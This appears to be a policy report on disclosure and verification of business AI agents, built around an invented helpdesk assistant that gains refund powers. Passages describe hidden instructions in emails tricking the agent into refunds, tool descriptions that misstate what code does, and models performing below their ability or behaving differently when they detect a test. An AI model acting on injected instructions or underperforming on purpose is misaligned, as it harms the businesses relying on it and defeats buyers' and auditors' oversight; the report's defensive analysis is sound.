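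Dutta and Moharir call such changes "authority drift" and point out that they can happen while the model, the code and the component list stay the same. To test whether software could detect authority drift, they made 33 changes to their 13 records, such as adding a tool or removing an approval. Their program found and correctly classified all 33. Comparing two structured records is easy, so the result mainly shows that buyers wouldn't need to reread the whole document after an update. The program can't detect a change that the seller fails to record.

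OpenAI's dots give an idea of how many notices the rule would produce. For a company with ChatGPT Enterprise, the September launch would have required a first record. The second model, the switch to on-by-default, and the ability to sign in with stored passwords (if it reached the company's accounts) would each have required a revision. Four records in nine weeks is a lot for a small IT department to study. But the second model would mainly affect the performance field, so only the other two revisions would call for an urgent warning that the product could now do more, even though no one at the company had chosen the change.

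Some changes come from the buyer. If the retailer gives the assistant's account access to the payroll system, the seller won't know. The retailer has to update its own part of the record, and the product can help by displaying a warning when it detects an unneeded permission.

### The completed record for the helpdesk assistant

The table shows what the seller and the retailer might have written before and after the update. The product, figures and version numbers are invented.

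| Field | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Version 3.4; rented language model, low reasoning setting | Version 4.0; same model, high reasoning setting |
| Actions | Reads orders, payments and customer records; drafts replies | Also pays refunds (irreversible) and amends customer records (reversible from the log) |
| Authority needed | Read access to the customer database and billing system | Read and write access to both |
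| Authority requested | A standard account | No new request; uses the existing account |
| Authority granted (retailer) | Read and write | Read and write |
| Triggers | An employee's click | An employee's click or any incoming email |
| Approvals | An employee corrects and sends each draft | None by default; the setting "Hold refunds" makes refunds wait, but not changes to records |
| Autonomy: maximum / default / as configured | L1 / L1 / L1 | L5 / L5 / L5 |
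| Longest run without a person | One draft | Unlimited; up to 25 steps per email, with no daily limit on refunds |
| Other agents | None | None |
| Stop controls and logs | Employee closes the draft; log kept for 30 days | Administrator switches off the email trigger, but refunds already ordered go through; log kept for 90 days |
| Tested performance | 400 old complaints, one run each; employees sent 71% of drafts unchanged | 200 old complaints, six runs each, on a copy of the billing system; 98% correct on one try, 94% on four out of four; a clerk takes about four minutes |
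| Known failures | Sometimes quotes the wrong order if a customer has several | Also may pay twice if a customer writes from two addresses; hidden instructions obtained a refund in 3 of 150 test attacks |

The retailer could have acted on the first version. The assistant had write access but needed only read access, so an administrator could have restricted the account before the update existed. Version 4.0's first attempt to pay a refund would then have failed, and someone would have asked why the assistant had tried to pay one.

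In the second version, the results of the test attacks are more alarming than the error rate. Two attacks in a hundred succeeded, anyone can send the retailer an email, and there is no daily limit on refunds. An attacker could keep sending messages until some worked. A retailer that read those entries together would probably switch on "Hold refunds" and ask the seller for a spending limit. It would also learn that the setting doesn't cover changes to customer records, so the agent would still make those at L5.

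### Will anyone read it?

One objection is that most buyers won't read such a record. University security offices lacked the staff to check 300 questionnaire answers, and a city privacy specialist who received performance figures couldn't tell whether they were good. A retailer that uses 50 software products would have to read 50 records, each with its own revisions. Adding fields could even make the one important line harder to find, since a seller can comply fully while listing it among dozens of harmless ones.

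A short summary on top of the detailed record would deal with much of this. For the helpdesk update it might read:

> From version 4.0, this product pays refunds and changes customer records when an email arrives. By default, no employee approves these actions. The product uses the account you have already given it. Switching on "Hold refunds" makes refunds wait for approval.

A shop manager can understand that in a few seconds and knows what to do next. Los Angeles restaurant grades worked with even less text, but the retailer could not learn from a single letter which setting to change.

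The detail underneath would be mainly for software. A program could compare the permissions the agent needs with those its account has, or compare a new record with the old one and report only the changes that widen what the agent can do. Large buyers could run such a program themselves, but a small retailer would depend on its suppliers. For instance, its billing provider could show a warning when an agent's account can make payments that the agent's record does not list.

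Alerts can also become too numerous to be useful, as they did for component lists. An alert about a new refund function would be relevant more often than one about a component, because it would describe the product's own actions. It would still be irrelevant to a buyer that never connected the product to its billing system, so alerts should be filtered by each buyer's settings.

A summary also lets the seller lead with good news. "Now resolves complaints in seconds" would be true of version 4.0 but would leave out what the agent can do with the retailer's money. The rule should therefore specify the summary's contents: any irreversible action that the agent can take without approval, what can trigger it, the account it uses and the setting that stops it. If those four facts come directly from the fields of the detailed record, a seller can't soften the summary without also falsifying the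 record.

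## How each kind of claim could be verified

A seller could fill in every field of an agent disclosure and still get some of them wrong. How a buyer could find out depends on the kind of claim. For the helpdesk assistant:

- The retailer hardly needs to check a claim about permissions, such as "needs only read access", because it can grant read access and nothing else.
- It can try out the triggers, the approval setting and the stop control in a trial installation.
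- It can only sample the assistant's performance and its resistance to attack, which depend on thousands of future emails.
- It usually can't inspect the computer that runs the model, so it will struggle to confirm the model and version.
- It can't learn what the seller knows about past failures unless someone has access to the seller's files.

### What sellers write when nobody checks

Since late 2020, Apple has required developers of new and updated apps to state on a label which data an app collects and whether it uses that data to track people. Google added a similar "Data Safety Section" in 2022. Developers fill in Apple's labels by hand, and *The Design of the User Interfaces for Privacy Enhancements for Android* (2021) points out that nothing connects a label to the app's code. It cites a journalist who compared several labels with the data the apps sent over the network and found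 inaccuracies.

*Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) recounts that researchers later made the same kind of comparison for 5,102 iPhone apps, checking both the types of data and the stated purposes. The paper itself compared labels with privacy policies for about 100 times as many apps. Comparing two documents takes much less work than observing an app, but it proves less. If the label and the policy disagree, at least one is wrong, but if they agree, the developer may have made the same mistake in both. A buyer who compares a seller's disclosure with the seller's brochure has the same problem.

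Some of the errors are probably honest mistakes. *The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (2023) cites interviews with 12 iPhone developers whose mistakes included reporting too much as well as too little, and a developer with something to hide has no reason to report too much. Better tools could prevent such mistakes. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023) mentions one that analyses an app's code to help developers produce a label.

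Descriptions of agent tools have similar faults. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a model chooses a tool by reading its description, without seeing its code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers. The comparison flagged mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.9%), and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

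The most common fault, found in 35% of the flagged tools, was a description that included something the code did not do. According to one description, a user had to approve every order before the tool submitted it to a trading exchange, but the code submitted orders immediately. A seller that built a product on such a tool could mistakenly, but in good faith, tell its customers that orders wait for approval. About a quarter of the flagged tools had side effects that their descriptions left out. Another tool was described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploaded them to an outside service.

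The program flagged 1,907 of the 17,030 tools it could check, or 11%, but the true rate of faulty descriptions is probably somewhat lower. When Shi and colleagues tried the program on 400 real tools that they had labelled by hand, it caught 192 of 197 faulty descriptions but also flagged eight of 203 sound ones. If its error rates were the same on the whole collection, about a third of its flags would be false alarms, and about 8% of the tools would have faulty descriptions.

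The record is worse for "skills", folders of written instructions and scripts that an agent follows using whatever access it already has. A skill's author can list the tools it uses, but *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and found such a list in only 770. Of those lists, 59% left out something the skill could do, 39% included something it did not need, and some did both. Only 22% matched the skill. The figures come from a scanner built by the company where three of the five researchers work, and no outsider has evaluated it.

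Reading a skill's code is not enough to find such problems. *SkillScope* (2026) confirmed that 6,590 of 68,312 skills took actions beyond what their task required. In 5,541 of them the problem lay in the written instructions, and in 1,498 it lay in the code.

### Limits that the buyer's own systems enforce

Pandey and colleagues note that earlier studies of phone apps, browser extensions and voice-assistant apps found the opposite mistake, where developers asked for more permissions than they needed. They attribute the difference to enforcement. Android blocks an app from any protected access it has not declared, so leaving something out breaks the app. The list in a skill only spares the user some confirmation prompts and restricts nothing, so an author loses little by leaving things out.

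A buyer can get the same protection as a phone user by making its own systems enforce the disclosed limits. Many online services use the OAuth standard, which lets a program act on an account without knowing the password. The service gives the program an access token that grants specific permissions, called scopes, such as "read payments". The program presents the token with each request, and the service refuses any request outside those scopes.

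*Restricted API keys*, a guide for customers of the payment company Stripe, explains how keys can set similar limits in a payment system. Anyone who holds an ordinary secret key can do anything in the account, including issuing refunds. For a restricted key, the customer sets access to each type of record to "None", "Read" or "Write". The default is "None", and any request the key doesn't permit fails with an error. Stripe recommends restricted keys especially for AI agents, with a separate key for each service. With a read-only key, the updated helpdesk assistant's first refund would have failed with a message naming the missing permission.

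Enforcement exposes a seller that declares too little, but it gives sellers a reason to declare too much. The buyer can use the service's own request log to correct excess declarations. Stripe advises customers to run the program in a test account, list the requests that succeeded, and remove any permission the program did not use. According to Stripe's *API keys*, a customer can also tag a restricted key as belonging to an autonomous agent, which should make the agent's requests easier to find.

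A permission can also cover more than its name suggests. According to Stripe's *API permissions reference*, a retailer that lets the assistant write customer records so it can fix misspelt addresses also lets it delete customers and change their balances. Apps built on Stripe must request a permission for each type of record they use. In an example in Stripe's *Permissions reference*, an app requests permission to read customer records and states its purpose as getting the customer's phone number. The permission covers more than phone numbers, and nothing in the permission itself confines the app to its stated purpose.

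Scopes also do not usually limit amounts. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope specifies a kind of operation but not the objects and sums a task involves, so the same permission may allow a $5 refund and a $5,000 one. It proposes permissions tied to each task. Until such permissions are common, the buyer needs a separate spending limit, preferably in the billing system, where the agent cannot change it.

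Some risks come from combining permissions that are harmless on their own. Pandey and colleagues counted 628 skills that combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The updated helpdesk assistant needs all three to do its job, because it reads customer records, reads emails from strangers and sends replies. Checking any one permission would not stop a hostile email from causing it to send one customer's address to another.

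Enforcement also works only if someone turns it on. The Model Context Protocol's draft authorisation rules advise programs to request only the scopes they need and to ask for more when necessary. But the protocol's specification, as quoted in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), states that it "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and leaves consent to the application that runs the agent. *Options, Not Clicks* also describes how consent weakens as users click "Always Allow" or approve requests without reading them. Permissions that were narrow at installation may therefore be broad a few months later, so the buyer should review them regularly.

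### Watching a trial installation

The buyer can test claims about triggers, approvals and stop controls by installing the product with invented customers and a copy of the billing system. The retailer could send an email asking for a refund while no employee is logged in. If a refund appears in the billing system, an outsider can trigger a payment. The retailer could then switch on "Hold refunds" and repeat the test. Finally, it could stop the agent in the middle of a task to see how long the agent takes to stop and which payments still go through. The whole process might take an afternoon.

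The retailer should rely on the billing system's log for these tests and compare the assistant's own log with it. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade evidence by who could have altered it without anyone noticing. An agent's own account of its actions ranks lowest. Logs that the provider controls rank one step higher, because the agent can't change them but the provider can. Neither the agent nor its seller controls a log kept by the retailer's billing company.

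An unaltered log can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a system that recorded web pages but stopped reading at about eight megabytes. It produced a valid digital fingerprint of each page, but for 74 pages the fingerprint may have covered only the first part. They propose that every record state whether the observation finished, what it covered and what it left out. The record of the retailer's trial, for example, might state that it lasted five days, covered only refund and address requests, and included no photographs.

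A trial can only reveal what happens during it. Pandey and colleagues ran nearly all of the 6,309 skills once in an isolated environment. They judged from the files that about half could use a shell, which lets a program run almost any command on a computer, but only about one in twelve did so during the run. Some skills also came with a setup script that would permanently change the agent's configuration, but it never ran because nothing in their files called it.

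Reading and running the skills also revealed different problems. Of the 3,339 skills in which at least one method found a risk, both methods found one in only 978. Reading alone found a risk in 1,653, and running alone in 708. Some of those 708 may be false leads, because most skills ran only once, with no comparison run to show what the agent would have done without the skill. A buyer that can get the code should use both methods.

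Network records are limited in a similar way. If the agent runs on the buyer's computers, a record of its connections would reveal an upload like the one by the supposedly local PDF tool. If it runs on the seller's servers, the buyer sees only the requests that reach its own systems, so the seller could pass customer data to another company without leaving a trace at the retailer.

### What a test can prove

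A single unapproved refund disproves the claim that the product cannot issue refunds without approval. However many tests the product passes, they can show only that such refunds are probably rare, because an untested email could still trigger one.

Suppose the retailer gives the assistant 300 complaints and it handles all of them correctly. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

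*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The upper bound is just under 1%, so the perfect result is still compatible with up to about 100 errors in 10,000 tickets. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives a good approximation of this bound. To bring the bound down to one error in 10,000 tickets, the retailer would need about 30,000 trials without a mistake.

The same arithmetic applies to checking a scanner. Pandey and colleagues read 140 randomly chosen skills that their scanner had cleared of malicious intent and found no malicious ones. This puts an upper bound of 2.1% on the share of cleared skills that are malicious. The scanner cleared 5,971 skills, so it could still have missed up to about 125, compared with the 338 it flagged.

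The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the real work. If the retailer's 300 trials were 30 complaints repeated ten times each, and the assistant's success or failure on a given complaint rarely changed between repeats, the test would provide little more evidence than 30 trials, and the bound would be close to 10%. If the retailer picked complaints from a quiet month, the result might not hold for returns after Christmas.

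In an acceptance test, the buyer decides before the purchase what result the product must achieve. Suppose the retailer wants to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%. It could test the product on 150 complaints and reject it after a single error, but a product with a true error rate of 1% would then pass only 22% of the time. With 386 complaints, the retailer could allow three errors at the same confidence, and the product with a 1% error rate would pass 46% of the time. Larger tests are fairer to sellers but take more work, since someone has to judge every answer.

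These bounds can make a system look safer against attacks than it is. In the invented record for version 4.0, hidden instructions obtained a refund in 3 of 150 test attacks. The upper bound on the success rate is about 5%, but it applies only to attacks like those in the test. Attackers don't pick their emails at random, and one who finds wording that works will use it again. Even if all 150 attacks had failed, that would be little evidence of safety against a method nobody had tried.

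A model may also perform below its ability when tested, either because the test fails to draw out the ability or because the model behaves differently when it detects a test. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI assurance, argues more broadly that current methods are informative but that people routinely treat their results as more conclusive than they are.

When a test can't rule out a costly failure, an enforced limit can reduce the loss. If the billing system caps the assistant's refunds at $500 a day, the retailer knows its maximum daily loss from refunds, whatever the error rate. The retailer still needs the test to decide whether the assistant handles complaints well.

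### Proving which version is running

Every test result applies to one version of the software. A buyer that runs the software on its own computers can confirm that it has the tested version by comparing the file's hash with the one in the seller's signed record, as with a software bill of materials. This check is reliable and takes little effort, and it also covers the model if the buyer has the model's files.

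Most agents use a model on someone else's servers, so the buyer has no model files to check. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could advertise one model and serve another, on purpose or by mistake. The substitute could be a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a version with extra training, or a different company's model. The seller of the helpdesk assistant might also receive a substitute without knowing it, because it rents its model.

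Outsiders have to detect model substitution from the replies alone. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for a form that is harder to detect, in which the provider uses the cheaper model for only some requests. A single reply can't reveal this, and honest providers also differ in how they run the same model. The researchers collected 143,955 replies and tested their method on 26 honest services, each offering one of two models. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each service. When a tenth of the requests went to a substitute, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups.

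That is useful evidence but a weak basis for accusing a supplier. At the highest false-alarm rate, a buyer that checked an honest provider monthly would have about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, if the checks were independent. Anyone can also download the files of the two models in the study, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, so an auditor can study how the genuine model writes, which is not possible for a closed model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that many checking methods need access that hosted services don't give to customers and outside auditors, who see only a fixed interface. The retailer sees even less, because the assistant's finished emails combine the model's text with the seller's instructions and templates.

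Secure hardware could offer stronger proof. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, compute a hash of what they loaded, and sign that hash with a key built into the chip. A buyer could compare the signed hash with the hash of the version an auditor tested, without seeing the model itself. The comparison covers only what was hashed, so if the seller keeps the agent's instructions or list of tools outside the protected area, it can change them without changing the signed hash.

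The technique is still at an early stage for large models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried evaluations inside protected hardware, but only on small systems not in commercial use. *Position* proposes that by 2028 developers of the most capable models could submit to the EU a certificate, including the hash, from a 72-hour audit inside such hardware.

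For now, the retailer could rerun the same few dozen complaints every week in the trial installation. A sudden change in the results would suggest that the seller had changed something, though a small change could go unnoticed. The seller could also recognise the complaints if they never varied.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Buyers cannot check some claims themselves, such as how many failures the seller has recorded or whether it left bad results out of its report. An outside auditor could check these, but the seller would normally choose and pay the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much that arrangement matters.

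Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures their pollution and reports to the state regulator. Factories in one study reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

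The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
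- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where the auditors did not know this might happen. For particulates, a form of air pollution, those auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. The auditors had reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, compared with 19% in the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, they had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

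The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from using better firms. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

The experiment tested all four parts together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, without repeat checks, an auditor could take the higher pay and report as before. The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

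The conflict of interest would be much the same for AI agents, since an auditor that a seller can replace has a reason to be lenient. Repeat checks would be harder. Two engineers with the same instruments should get similar readings from the same chimney, but a model's replies vary, so one honest tester might count three errors in 300 complaints and another might count seven. The checks would need to allow for chance, and both testers would need the same version. The regulator in Gujarat could also close a plant or cut off its electricity, whereas an audit of a helpdesk product would have consequences only if buyers or a regulator acted on it.

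Someone would also have to run the central fund. An online marketplace for agents or an insurer could do this by charging every seller a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

### Graded audits of AI

"Audited" can mean anything from three weeks of questions to years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show buyers how thorough an audit was. The levels are meant for developers of the most advanced AI, not for companies that build products on other developers' models.

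| Level | What the auditor does | What it can miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests the system from outside, reads documents and interviews key staff for weeks or a few months | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Available |
| AAL-2 | Repeats some of the company's own tests over months and checks that the tested model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
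| AAL-3 | Has full access to models and records for years, with continuous monitoring | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
| AAL-4 | Adds hardware proof, several independent teams and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

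Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Several of these researchers work at organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from more demand for audits. The audited company may pay its own auditor at the lower levels, but someone else must pay at AAL-3, in line with the Gujarat result.

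Even the cheapest level, an AAL-1 audit, would be a heavy expense for a small seller. It would cost at least $600 per customer for a seller with 500 customers, and at least $15,000 per customer for a seller with 20. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, and they want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. The helpdesk assistant's move to version 4.0 should have cancelled any earlier finding about what it could do.

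AI auditors might lower the cost, but an auditor built on the same model as the product may share its blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three questions: who controls the auditor, how many AI components it shares with the system it audits, and how hard the evidence is to falsify. The lowest of the three is the overall grade. They use a formula from survey statistics to show what shared components do to a panel of *n* auditors whose misses have a correlation of ρ:

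effective number of auditors = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between any two auditors' errors (ρ) is 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most two. In one cited study, nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a typical internal audit, with a company team, a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs, would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The calculation uses assumed inputs, including that 90% of the second agent's misses come from weaknesses it shares with the audited agent. It shows how badly shared weaknesses could hurt an audit but doesn't measure their effect in practice.

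*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) also bases the overall rating on the weakest part. An auditor who doesn't get enough access to judge one stage of a system's development must give the whole system the lowest of four ratings. This gives sellers a reason to grant access. The rule would also suit agent disclosures, because strong evidence for one field can't make up for having none for another.

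### The best check for each field

An ordinary buyer can do most of these checks itself if its own systems enforce permissions and keep logs. The costs are rough estimates for a product like the helpdesk assistant.

| Field | Best check | Cost | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Compare hashes if the buyer holds the files; otherwise rerun fixed tests regularly | Low with the files, moderate without | Whether a hosted service uses the stated model for every request |
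| Actions | Compare the list with the running configuration, and block everything not on it | Low if the seller provides the configuration | Harmful combinations of permitted actions |
| Authority | Grant only the declared permissions and remove those the log shows are unused | Low | Amounts and purposes within a broad permission |
| Triggers | Set off each listed trigger, then look for actions that nobody started | Low, once a trial installation exists | Rare or delayed triggers |
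| Approvals | Attempt each sensitive action and see whether it waits | Low | Whether staff read what they approve |
| Longest run without a person | Set spending and request limits in the buyer's own systems, then try to exceed them | Low | Activity that never reaches those systems |
| Other agents | Give each agent its own key and examine network records | Moderate | Agents that the seller's servers call |
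| Stop controls and logs | Stop the agent mid-task and compare its log with the billing system's | Low | Whether the control works during an attack or a heavy load |
| Tested performance | Run an acceptance test on several hundred of the buyer's own cases | Moderate to high, because people must judge the answers | Rare errors, and cases unlike those in the test |
| Known failures | Have an auditor read incident files and interview staff | High; AAL-1 starts at about $300,000 and does not detect concealment | Failures that the seller hid or never looked for |

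## Why sellers stay silent or vague, and when silence gives them away

The claims about an AI agent that are hardest for a buyer to check concern facts the seller already has, such as the agent's test results and past failures. In economic theory, a seller will publish such facts under certain conditions, even when they are bad, because buyers would take silence to mean something worse. Economists call this unravelling. If those conditions held for AI agents, a law against lying would be enough without a duty to disclose. Several of the conditions don't hold, and each missing condition gives sellers a different reason to keep quiet.

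### How silence unravels

Suppose four companies sell helpdesk assistants that differ only in how well they resist hidden instructions in emails. Each company has tested its own product. A retailer that knew the results would pay $100,000 a year for product A, $48,000 for B, $30,000 for C and $18,000 for D. The sellers can withhold their results but can't lie about them.

If nobody publishes, the retailer can't tell the products apart and offers each seller the average, $49,000. A's product is worth more than that, so A publishes. The retailer then offers the remaining three sellers their own, lower average, which gives B a reason to publish, and so on.

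| Round | Sellers still silent | Offer to a silent seller | Who publishes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | $49,000 | A, to get $100,000 |
| 2 | B, C, D | $32,000 | B, to get $48,000 |
| 3 | C, D | $24,000 | C, to get $30,000 |
| 4 | D | $18,000 | D gets $18,000 either way |

A retailer that can follow the reasoning will skip the rounds and offer any silent seller $18,000 from the start, and A, B and C will publish immediately.

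The argument holds even without competition. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) applies it to a single seller of boxes of apples. Each box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. A buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". By the same logic, "at least six" means exactly six, and a retailer should read "at least 90% of decisions are correct" as 90%.

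Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of information and chooses which to show. The buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by showing everything. Milgrom notes that this is demanding, because the buyer must be able to check even the statement "I have reported everything I know".

Between them, the two papers rely on these assumptions:

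- The seller knows the facts, and buyers know that it does.
- Disclosing the facts and checking them cost nothing.
- The seller can leave things out but cannot lie.
- Buyers notice what is missing and assume the worst about it.
- All buyers agree on which products are better.

Grossman also considered qualities that are too hard to describe or verify, such as how well a car is built. In that case, the seller can guarantee against something easy to observe, such as a breakdown, and buyers will be suspicious of a seller that offers less than a full guarantee. The helpdesk seller could offer to reimburse the retailer for any refund obtained through hidden instructions. But Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product. The chance of a bad refund also depends on the retailer, which decides which accounts the assistant can use and whether refunds wait for approval.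 A seller with a good product could therefore refuse the guarantee because it doesn't trust its customers' settings.

### When disclosing costs money

In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure to the model of voluntary disclosure. The cost can be the price of verifying the facts or the harm from competitors learning them. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford course slides by Smith, gives the general condition for disclosure, which is easy to solve in a simple case.

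Let a product's quality be what an informed buyer would pay for it, measured as a share of the price of the best possible product. Suppose sellers' qualities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and disclosure costs *c* on the same scale. Sellers above some cutoff *T* disclose, and those below it stay silent. Buyers then value a silent seller at the average of everything below the cutoff, which is *T*/2. A seller exactly at the cutoff must be equally well off either way:

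*T* − *c* = *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*

Suppose the best possible helpdesk assistant would earn a small seller $1 million, and only an outside audit costing $300,000 would convince buyers. The audit then costs 0.3 of the most the seller could earn, and the quality cutoff for disclosing is 0.6, so a seller with a slightly better than average product would stay silent. If the cost reaches 0.5, no seller discloses. For a seller that could earn $30 million, the same audit costs only 0.01 and the cutoff is 0.02. Buyers should therefore treat a large company's silence as stronger evidence of a weak product than a small company's.

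Verrecchia later found that the cutoff also depends on how precise the information is. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) summarises his finding that firms disclose more of their information when it is precise, because withholding it hurts them more. A seller that has run 30,000 trials would find it harder to stay silent than one that has run 30.

Smith mentions a common criticism of assuming a fixed disclosure cost, which is that the real cost may depend on the results a seller discloses. Good results can attract competitors, and Smith cites a model by Wagenhofer in which firms may therefore disclose only middling ones. A buyer would then have no simple way to interpret silence, because it could mean that the product is very bad or very good.

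### When the buyer cannot tell hiding from not knowing

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information even when publishing it would not hurt the business. Smith's explanation, derived from this work, is that some managers have nothing to publish and can't prove it. A seller with bad results can then pass for one that never tested.

Take the same spread of qualities from 0 to 1, with no cost of disclosure. Let *t* be the share of sellers that have tested their products. The silent sellers are a mixture:

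- Untested sellers make up 1 − *t* of the market. Their average quality is 1/2, because nothing is known about them.
- Tested sellers below the cutoff make up *tT* of the market. Their average quality is *T*/2.

Buyers value a silent seller at the average of this mixture. A tested seller exactly at the cutoff gets *T* if it publishes, so the average of the mixture must also equal *T*:

*T* = [(1 − *t*)/2 + *tT*²/2] / [(1 − *t*) + *tT*]

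Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

*tT*² + 2(1 − *t*)*T* − (1 − *t*) = 0

and the positive solution simplifies to

*T* = √(1 − *t*) / (1 + √(1 − *t*))

The cutoff is about 0.41 if half the sellers have tested, and falls to about 0.24 if 90% have. The table applies the formula to a market of 100 sellers.

| Sellers that have tested | Cutoff | Publish results | Hide results | Have no results | Share of silent sellers that are hiding something |
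|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.41 | 29 | 21 | 50 | 29% |
| 90 | 0.24 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 68% |
| 99 | 0.09 | 90 | 9 | 1 | 90% |

When testing spreads from 50 sellers to 90, the number that hide their results hardly changes, but a seller's silence becomes stronger evidence that it is hiding them. A silent seller probably has no results when few companies test, but is probably hiding some when nearly all do.

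For AI agents, how much a seller's silence reveals depends on which information is missing. The helpdesk seller attached the refund tool, wrote the email trigger and chose the default approval setting, so it can't plausibly be ignorant of any of them. A buyer can therefore reasonably treat silence about actions, triggers and approvals as bad news. Silence about how the product responds to hostile emails is ambiguous, because it is much more plausible that a small seller has never measured this.

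Smith cites research finding that managers publish forecasts of bad news more often than voluntary-disclosure models can explain, and suggests that the managers may want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit. A seller that hopes to renew its contracts has similar reasons to be open. Grossman and Milgrom both leave out such reasons, and Grossman does so deliberately, to give the seller the strongest motive to mislead.

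### Buyers who don't take silence as bad news

More than half the safety fields in the 2025 AI Agent Index were blank. If buyers of AI agents assumed the worst about every blank, sellers would have filled in far more of them. The Index can't show whether sellers left fields blank because disclosure was too expensive, because they had nothing to report, or because their customers didn't mind.

Laboratory evidence makes the last explanation plausible. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), volunteers played a game in which a sender chose whether to disclose information to a receiver, who then acted. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough when they got nothing. The researchers also asked both sides what they expected. Senders withheld more or less depending on how they thought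 receivers would respond, and on average their expectations were correct.

The receivers lacked scepticism when they did not get repeated feedback on their decisions. Buyers of business software seldom get such feedback. A retailer might choose a helpdesk product twice in a decade and never learn what the losing bidders left out. The game is also simpler than a purchase, because a receiver who gets no information can see that the sender chose not to disclose it.

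The effect of trusting buyers can be worked out for the even spread of qualities. Suppose that every seller has tested, disclosure is free, and a share *n* of buyers values a silent seller at 1/2, as if silence meant nothing. The other buyers value it correctly at *T*/2. If the seller earns the average of what buyers offer, the cutoff is

*T* = *n*/2 + (1 − *n*)*T*/2, so *T* = *n* / (1 + *n*)

When half the buyers are trusting, every seller whose product is worth less than one third stays silent. The trusting buyers pay 0.5 for these products, which are worth 0.17 on average. When only one buyer in five is trusting, sellers whose products are worth less than 0.17 can still stay silent.

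Some buyers don't know there is anything to ask about. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a single seller whose customers are not all aware that the product might have a harmful effect. In the model, the seller is less likely to disclose when a larger share of customers is unaware. It had never occurred to anyone at the retailer that an email could trigger a payment, so a brochure that didn't mention triggers would not have looked incomplete to them. A standard form with a row labelled "Triggers" would help even if the seller left it empty, because buyers would see the label and know to ask.

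Disclosure can also fail if buyers are too sceptical to use it. Milgrom describes an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores whatever the salesman reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful. He sets it aside as unnatural because a sensible buyer would not ignore precise information. But a security office that receives 300 answers and has no time to read them may ignore them, which leaves its sellers little reason to write careful answers.

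### More autonomous for the customer, less for the reviewer

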